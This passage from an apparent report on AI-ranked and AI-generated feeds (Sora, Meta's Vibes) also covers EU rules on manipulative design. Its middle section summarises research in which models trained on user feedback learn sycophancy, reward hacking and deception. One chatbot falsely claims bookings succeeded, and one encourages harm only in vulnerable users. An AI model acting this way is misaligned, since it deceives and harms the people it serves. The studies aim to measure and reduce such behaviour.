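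The alternatives also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.04 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of the decline came from adding news and challenging stereotypes. The extra time people spent on X may therefore not mean they enjoyed it more, since they might have scrolled further to find the posts they had come for. Ranking for social benefit can conflict with what users want, just as ranking for engagement can, but the conflict may be avoidable. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes a field experiment on the social network Bluesky in which another alternative gave people a more accurate picture of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable.

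The same methods could also make a feed more divisive. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, about 11 additional hostile posts a day were enough to make people colder towards their opponents, and most participants did not notice the change in their feeds. Real users had written all of those posts, and the language model only identified them. A platform owner could therefore shift opinion without publishing any false or AI-written messages.

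Users could make some of these decisions themselves. Piccardi (2025), in *Down-ranking Polarizing Content Lowers Emotional Temperature on Social Media*, describes growing interest in letting people choose the principles behind their feeds, and says that Bluesky and X are moving in this direction. With a language model, someone could ask in ordinary words for more local news and fewer arguments. People could then state their considered preferences before they start scrolling, without answering a survey after every post. Judging by the simulated Twitter timeline, many might also ask to see less from their political opponents.

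## Feeds filled with generated posts and videos

In the feed experiments, the ranking software only reordered posts that people had already written. A feed like this can show only what people have made. A person who loves videos about restoring old tractors will eventually run out of good ones, and the software then has to show something else. A platform that could generate videos could make another one about tractors, measure how long the person watched it, and adjust the next one.

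Human creators already make more of what draws views. If a tractor restorer's video about rust gets twice the usual views, the restorer will probably make more videos about rust. Generating the videos with AI would be quicker and cheaper, and it would work even for subjects that nobody wants to film.

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated videos. Users decided what to generate, and software selected which videos each viewer saw. No large platform appears to have generated videos in response to what holds a particular viewer's attention.

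### Codes for existing videos

The term "generative recommendation" often refers to systems that generate only the identifier of an existing item, rather than a new post or video. The platform gives each video a short code, such as 41-7-203, and similar videos get similar codes. A model learns from the sequences of codes for videos that people have watched, much as a language model learns from sequences of words, and generates the code likely to come next. The platform then looks up the video with that code.

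Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported in 2025 that a system of this type, OneRec, had increased the time people spent in its apps by around 1%. The gain came from choosing better among existing videos, so it is not evidence that generated videos hold attention.

A system that generates the item itself would produce a new video's pictures and sound. In 2023, Wang, Lin and colleagues proposed one that would edit or create short videos based on a viewer's clicks and instructions. It could learn from the same viewing records as OneRec but would need far more computation for each recommendation.

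### Generate, show, measure, generate again

Suppose a platform wants people to watch more of a ten-second clip of a cat baking bread. It generates eight versions, shows each to 500 randomly chosen viewers, and bases eight more on the version with the longest average viewing time.

The approximation that described choosing the best of twelve chatbot replies also applies here:

gain ≈ i × r × σ

σ is how much the versions truly differ in average viewing time, say 0.5 seconds. The factor i is about 1.42 for the best of eight. The correlation r between measured and true viewing times depends on the number of viewers, n, and on how much individual viewers differ, s, which might be 4 seconds:

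r = σ / √(σ² + s²/n)

With 500 viewers per version, r is 0.94 and the first round adds about 0.67 seconds of viewing. If the platform instead shows all eight versions once to a single person, r falls to 0.12 and the gain falls to 0.09 seconds, because one person's reactions are too noisy for the system to learn much from them. A platform would probably learn from many viewers which kinds of clip work, and use each person's history to decide which kind to generate for them.

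Later rounds would add less as the versions became more alike. As with engagement ranking, the platform could also end up favouring clips that people find hard to stop watching but don't value.

Parts of this loop already exist:

| Step | Ads on Meta | AI video feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Generate versions | Software suggests them and the advertiser selects | Users request them |
| Show them and measure the response | Automatic | Automatic |
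| Generate again | Software suggests new ads based on successful ones | Users remix clips they have seen |
| Generate for one viewer | Planned, by assembling ads from product details | Only proposed |

Remixing is a slower version of the loop that depends on people. They copy what they like from the clips that the ranking has promoted, so the ranking influences what people make as well as what they watch.

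### The Sora app

OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025 in the US and Canada, by invitation only. Users described a scene, and the Sora 2 model turned it into a short video with sound. After recording their face and voice once, users could put themselves into clips or let friends add them.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), lists "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation" among the company's concerns about the feed. OpenAI promised not to optimise the feed for time spent and to design it to "maximize creation, not consumption". By default, the feed favoured clips from people the user followed or interacted with, and clips likely to inspire the user to make something. Users could also tell the ranking software in ordinary words what they wanted to see, and the app periodically asked about their well-being and offered to adjust the feed. The app had a default daily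 limit on how many clips teenagers saw in the feed. Parents could turn off personalisation, but they could also lift the limits on endless scrolling.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists what the personalisation could draw on:

- the user's posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes, and their approximate location
- their ChatGPT history, unless they turned this off
- how other people had responded to the clip, including views, likes, remixes and requests to see less like it
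- the creator's follower count and the success of their earlier posts

Most of these signals would be familiar to an engineer at Meta or X. The supposed difference was the goal of predicting whether someone would like a clip and want to "riff off" it. OpenAI did not say how much each signal counted, so outsiders could not tell how far getting people to create videos outweighed ordinary engagement. Using ChatGPT history was more unusual. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about training a puppy could get dog videos without having watched any.

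OpenAI also blamed other apps' problems partly on how those apps make money. Its only stated plan for making money from Sora was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. But Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as a bid for attention and potentially for the advertising money that short videos attract.

OpenAI promised to encourage making videos over watching them. But each new clip used a lot of computing power, while showing an existing clip to one more person cost almost nothing, so a company trying to stop losing money on such an app would have a reason to encourage watching instead. Sora closed before anyone could see whether OpenAI would keep its promise under that pressure.

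### Why Sora closed

Sora reached a million downloads in five days. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites figures from the analytics company Appfigures showing that downloads fell 32% in December 2025 and another 45% in January 2026, to 1.2 million. This implies about 3.2 million downloads in November and 2.2 million in December.

Download figures don't show how many users stayed. Sora's daily users peaked at about a million soon after launch, then dropped to around half that and never recovered, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. At 500,000 daily users, a loss of $1 million a day is $2 per user per day.

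OpenAI announced the closure of its Sora video app on 24 March 2026. It said it was doing so to focus its staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI also faced copyright problems, and that some people inside the company worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's computing resources to a new model for coding and business products.

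OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later described getting "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and scrolling for three hours one Saturday. The headline of Constantin's (2026) article, *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, suggests that OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason, but the article's summary gives the computing cost as the reason. The closure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI found Sora's feed too addictive. Half of Sora's daily users had left, which suggests that the feed was not too addictive.

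The Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that Sora might return. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was in talks with a start-up founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. The start-up wanted to turn Sora into a professional film-making tool, which would not bring back the feed. The two sides had not agreed terms.

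### Vibes and Pocket

Meta put its feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app, which also manages the company's smart glasses. Users could make a video from scratch, start from their own material or remix a clip from the feed. They could then post the result to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook, according to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025). This lets AI clips reach feeds that people already use, a route that Sora's app lacked.

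Meta said only that the Vibes feed would become "more personalized over time". Its launch post has no equivalent of OpenAI's promise not to aim for time spent. The safeguards in Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* concern people's likenesses. Users decide who can put them in a video, are notified when someone does, and can delete the result. Depending on the region, Meta can use activity in Vibes to personalise content and ads, as it does with chats.

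Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in February 2026, citing "strong early traction". It said use of Meta AI had grown steadily since Vibes launched but gave no numbers, according to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*. Meta AI has several functions, so growth in its use does not show how many people watch the videos. Particle.news' *Meta Pivots Facebook and Instagram Feeds to AI-Generated Content* mentions rising retention but gives no figure. It also mentions more than 20 billion images created, but that count does not measure viewing.

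Vibes lasted longer than Sora's app. In July 2026 Meta's help pages still gave instructions for the separate Vibes app, though it was not available everywhere. Meta can be more patient than OpenAI because its large advertising business could benefit from whatever Meta learns.

Also in July, Meta launched Pocket. *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences* (Gangwar, 2026) describes it as a feed of small games and other interactive items. Users describe what they want and AI writes the code. The items respond to touch and can use the player's camera and stored photos. One game could therefore show different players different things, such as their own dog as the hero, without the platform generating a new game for each of them.

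### What it would cost to make a clip for one person

Generating a Sora clip cost about $1.30, according to Outlook Respawn's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora*. The figure is second-hand but plausible. If most of the $1 million daily loss came from generating clips, users were making about 770,000 a day, or one and a half per daily user after the decline. That is within the free limit of about five a day.

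Suppose an advertiser pays one cent each time its ad appears, and the feed shows one ad after every five clips. Each clip watched then brings in 0.2 cents. If a clip cost $1.30 to make and had only one viewer, the cost would have to fall about 650-fold for the clip to break even. If the cost halved every six months, this would take almost five years.

However, the same clip would break even with 650 viewers, leaving aside the platform's other costs. A platform could make one video for everyone who likes restoring old tractors, rather than one for each person. Making videos for small groups could therefore become profitable long before making them for individuals, and the groups would be large enough to measure which versions work.

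Speed is another obstacle, because Sora took minutes to generate each clip. If a clip takes three minutes to make and ten seconds to watch, a viewer gets through 18 others before the system can produce a new one in response to the first. A platform could prepare clips in advance, but it would pay for some that nobody saw. Text and still images need much less computing power, so cost and speed are much smaller obstacles to a similar loop for written posts.

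### Plenty of supply, less demand

Falling production costs don't guarantee an audience. The music streaming service Deezer said in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that people faked plays to collect royalties. If the same share still applies, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks could make up less than 0.5% of all streams.

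These numbers show weak demand for AI tracks when Deezer labels them and keeps them out of recommendations, but not what would happen if Deezer promoted them. New music also competes with decades of older songs, so human-made tracks uploaded on the same days would probably get a small share of streams too. A fairer test would compare new AI tracks with new human ones that had the same chance of being recommended.

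Social feeds offer only rough equivalents. In the first half of December 2025, only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora clips reached a million views, according to Sherwood News. Some accounts that reposted Sora clips did best in the first week or two after the app's launch, and others stopped posting after a few weeks. YouTube's software could recommend these clips, whereas Deezer doesn't recommend AI music. But the count misses untagged clips, and without knowing how many clips people uploaded, we can't tell whether Sora clips did worse than ordinary videos. The 20 videos still drew a large audience, even though people could make such clips by typing a sentence.

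Sora's loss of users is stronger evidence that the novelty wore off, though it has a limitation similar to Deezer's. OpenAI said it was not trying to maximise viewing time, so the decline does not show how well an AI feed would keep people watching if its owner tried to. People may also tire of a feed made up entirely of AI videos but happily watch an occasional AI clip between videos from friends.

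Meta is in a better position to find out because it could randomly vary how many AI clips people see on Instagram, then compare how long they stay, how often they return and whether they say the time was worth it. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI would add "yet another huge corpus of content" to the company's recommendation system, Roth reports in *Mark Zuckerberg is excited to add more AI content*.

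## Models trained to win likes and sales

Meta trained an ad-writing model on click records, but its published test of the model did not cover whether the ads stayed truthful. Other researchers, mostly using simulated people, have studied what else a model learns when it is rewarded for pleasing an audience.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

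The audience was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, the model in training wrote two pitches, and each character picked the pitch it would buy from. The characters saw only the pitches, so they could not check claims against the product description.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the more popular of two pitches and discarded the other. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict each character's comments on both pitches, which can show why one was appealing.

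Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the texts for problems. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Texts with the problem, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% | +14% |
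| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | +189% |
| | | Harmful encouragement | 1.6% → 1.9% | +16% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% | −29% |
| | | Harmful encouragement | 1.0% → 1.4% | +40% |

El and Zou use the name Moloch's Bargain for this trade-off, in which competitive success comes with a loss of honesty and safety. Rejection fine-tuning had similar effects on average.

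The relative increases look large partly because the problems were rare to begin with. Qwen's 189% rise in disinformation was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation was from about 23 pitches to 27. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama model three times, it flagged between 18 and 26 pitches, so the difference of four could be noise. El and Zou's abstract pairs this 14% rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

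"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78. This test would also flag a correct number the model had learned in training, and would miss an invented quotation. The sales test was broader and covered any pitch that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

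El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more popular, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average, election disinformation did not change, and harmful encouragement fell by 6%.

Dishonesty probably explains little of the gain in sales. Llama's extra deceptive pitches made up about 0.3% of the total, so they could account for at most about 0.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from other things, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. This suggests a developer could remove the clearest deception and keep most of the extra sales.

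### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

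In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, every user rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. Williams and colleagues then made the setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice.

The chatbot received a short description of each user. The descriptions implied that the 2% were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people, but treating the two groups differently earned the most positive ratings. It also learned to treat them differently when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

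The remedies had limited success:

- Williams and colleagues mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which at most made up three-quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on general safety tests.
- They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it backfired. The chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

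Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, did not expose the problem either. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, probably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment does not show how many real people would do so, only that the number need not be large. Advertising platforms also know far more about their users than these short descriptions contained.

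### Training on hearts from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real people. Users of Meta AI can add a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then used it alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

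| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, in one case when the user had just greeted it. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This was a fairly harmless kind of reward hacking, and it would tend to shorten conversations.

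The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone. Their published results for the trained chatbots cover helpfulness and safety but not accuracy, so they do not show whether the chatbots became less truthful.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

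OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

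Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests looked good. Its list of changes did not include removing users' ratings from training. OpenAI published these promises within a week of the withdrawal, when it was too early to tell whether it would keep them.

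### Would real customers punish dishonesty?

Simulated audiences may reward dishonesty more than real ones do. El and Zou's characters could not complain, demand a refund, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere after discovering a lie, as real customers can.

Simulated customers also seem to be too agreeable. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) took conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, had a language model write the customer's next reply, and compared it with the real one. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. A model trained on simulated customers could therefore learn that pressure works better than it does. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation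 for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar bias in customer service, where AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

El and Zou also tested one of their models on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But the participants could not check the claims either, and did not buy or receive anything. The test is evidence that the pitches appealed to real people, but not that dishonest pitches would still succeed once buyers could complain or return products. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information.

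*Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compared a model trained on the most-liked comments on real videos with one trained on random comments. The first model's comments had about three times the predicted engagement of the second's. A model trained to deny climate change had lower predicted engagement than one trained to accept it, which suggests that audiences do not always favour falsehood.

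*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes another simulation, in which customers could look up a company's policy and lost trust when they caught the AI agent lying. The cases included a customer who was owed a refund that the company would rather not pay. The researchers first checked that the agent knew what the customer was owed. Training with rewards that favoured the business did not make lying detectably more common, and training for honesty reduced it. The customers' ability to check the policy may have helped limit lying, as may the models' earlier training.

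The GPT-4o update supports both sides of the argument. Users liked it in a short test, but OpenAI reversed it within days, partly because of user feedback. However, many people saw the update's behaviour at once. If a chatbot misled only 2% of its users, the company would receive far fewer complaints, and some of those users might never realise they had been misled.

Even when customers punish a lie, the model may not learn to avoid it. Suppose an honest ad sells 100 jackets at a profit of $20 each. An ad that falsely claims the jacket is waterproof sells 106, but eight buyers return theirs, and each return costs the shop $10 on top of the lost profit. The shop earns $1,880 instead of $2,000. A model rewarded for sales would still learn to make the claim, because it sells more jackets. To correct this, the shop would have to include returns in the reward.

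### Rating the purchase after it arrives

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with a chatbot that helped simulated customers choose among three products. The chatbot used a table of the products' features that the customers could not see. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. A chatbot trained on ratings given straight after the conversation claimed that two of them did.

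The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer separately from satisfaction. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose, but the average benefit fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have been better off buying nothing.

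Liang and colleagues then showed customers a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, before asking for a rating. The outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so a false promise no longer earned a better rating. Satisfaction and real benefit both rose during training. The method also improved both in a study with human participants, although the chatbots used older Llama models.

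A shop could apply this method by asking customers for ratings a week after delivery. It would work less well for social media posts, because someone who reads a false death toll in a post may never learn that it was false.

### Penalising dishonest tactics

A developer could also penalise deception directly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each prosecutor tried to convince a simulated juror and had a fixed list of evidence, which made it easier to identify anything the model invented.

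When the prosecutors were rewarded only for changing the juror's mind, they went from about one invented claim per case to more than six against a stubborn juror. They also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained for. Dishonest and coercive tactics were among those most closely associated with changing the juror's mind, but logical arguments also did well.

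Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic. Leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was:

reward = final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics

The stubborn juror started with a 10% belief in guilt, so the largest possible gain was 0.9. Using three forbidden tactics would cancel that gain.

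Combining the penalty with explicit guidance and honest examples written by a stronger model worked best. This reduced forbidden tactics by 72% for the smaller of the two main models and 60% for the larger. The models' persuasive effect still grew by 31% and 49%, respectively, compared with about 76% and 132% when they were trained for persuasion alone. Guidance and honest examples without a penalty helped at first, but the models soon returned to forbidden tactics.

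Some of the false claims the models made up seem to have been mistakes rather than lies, since training for persuasion also made the models worse at recognising when their own claims were false. But teaching them to spot these claims almost perfectly did not noticeably improve their behaviour.

The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. Another language model identified forbidden tactics for the penalty and also judged the final results, so any deception it missed would have been neither penalised nor counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that training models to be truthful can reward deception that is harder to detect.

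## Rules on manipulative advertising and addictive feeds

A company whose AI learns to mislead customers may be breaking European law, even if nobody at the company intended it. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

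A system falls under the ban only if it meets every condition in the article, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. There are four:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.
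- Its aim or its effect is to materially distort how a person or group behaves.
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition makes the ban much narrower than El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which does not require a harmful result.

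The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The Commission does not regard personalised advertising as manipulative in itself, and an ad system that chooses ads based on people's preferences is outside the ban unless it uses the forbidden techniques or exploits vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Following EU data protection and platform law can help a company show that it complies with the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

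### A loan ad in the middle of the night

Suppose a lender offers €500 for 30 days, asks for €650 back, and states the price clearly in its ad. The ad system, trained on signed loans, learns that people sign most often late at night, after reading about overdue rent, so it shows them the ad then, even though nobody programmed it to look for distress.

The first condition is the hardest to apply because the ad is accurate and visible, so the case has to rest on its timing. The Commission's guidelines help because they cover techniques that exploit psychological vulnerabilities, or situations in which people are easier to influence. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require a plan. The lender's position would be weaker still if it had seen a report showing who was borrowing and left the system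 running.

An experiment could test the second condition. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 distressed people borrow when they see the ad at night, and 12 of every 1,000 similar people borrow when they see it the following afternoon. The timing then accounts for 18 extra loans per 1,000 people. This is good evidence of changed behaviour but weaker evidence of impaired judgement, because people may think more about rent at night. To assess judgement, the experiment could also measure whether the night-time borrowers compared fewer prices or regretted the loan more often.

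Someone who pays €150 to keep their flat may be better off, but someone who takes out a second loan to repay the first may end up in serious debt. A regulator would have to show that this kind of harm was reasonably likely.

Article 5(1)(b) would probably be an easier route. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor areas who are desperate for money. Neither ban would cover the advert for the cashmere jumper aimed at people who feel low, because buying an unwanted jumper rarely causes significant harm.

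### Platform rules under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms whether or not they use AI. Several of its rules concern profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things about someone.

| Article | Rule | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their free choice | Online platforms |
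| 26(3) | No ads targeted by profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Online platforms |
| 28(2) | No ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor | Online platforms |
| 38 | At least one version of each feed that does not use profiling | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors, mental well-being and elections | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users |

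The ban on deceptive design has a large exception for practices that already fall under EU consumer or data protection law, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A shop that restarts its countdown clock is therefore subject to consumer law, which prohibits false claims that an offer is about to end.

The lender's system might break Article 26(3) if it inferred that someone was depressed, because depression is health information. If it used only the time of day and the pages someone had read, the company could argue that it had processed no sensitive data.

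Users get a feed without profiling only if they choose it, and the experiment on X suggests that turning an algorithm off does little to undo its earlier influence. The duty to reduce systemic risks goes further because it can require a platform to change its default feed.

### TikTok's feed under investigation

In February 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok, which has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Two years later the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations broke the DSA.

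The European Commission argues that TikTok assessed the risks of its design badly and did too little about them. It does not have to prove that TikTok harmed a particular person. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. Users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations.

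In November 2026 the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending videos on a theme such as sadness or body image. Each video may be acceptable under TikTok's rules, but a long series of them may still be harmful. TikTok says it has software that breaks up such series. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. The software deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so those figures don't show whether someone still sees five sad videos in a row.

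These findings are preliminary. IT-Online reports that TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and that the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. TikTok calls the February findings "categorically false" and has promised to fight them.

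In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable. One difficulty is that the DSA's articles never mention addictive design, so the Commission has to derive specific demands from a general duty to reduce risk.

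### An off switch for addictive features

Two recent EU proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, could make the rules more explicit. They are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative text of EU legislation, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit any business that sells to consumers online from using a deceptive or manipulative interface, which would close the gap left by the DSA's exception. A new blacklist would ban ten design tricks, such as fake notifications. The Commission could itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some violations across several countries.

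Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide a way to turn them off. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting businesses. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the settings to confuse and exhaust people, as cookie banners have. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in.

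The choice of an off switch seems inconsistent with the Commission's demand that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The law allows both, because the DSA can set stricter rules for the largest platforms, but users of smaller apps would get weaker protection. An off switch could still help people who know they scroll too much, though it would do less for those who never open the settings. The experiment in *Digital Addiction* showed that people use self-imposed limits when these are available.

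Two definitions in the proposal may matter as much as the switch. The proposal would count continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A misleading design could therefore be unfair because it keeps someone scrolling, even if they buy nothing. Consumers could also count as vulnerable because of a misfortune serious enough to impair their judgement, and this might include the borrower facing eviction.

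The proposal does less about ads aimed at such people. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on targeted ads leaves this ban out. The article covers only minors and sensitive data. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force.

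### US juries and addictive design

In the United States, people who say feeds harmed them have sued under older negligence and consumer protection laws. A young woman in Los Angeles alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

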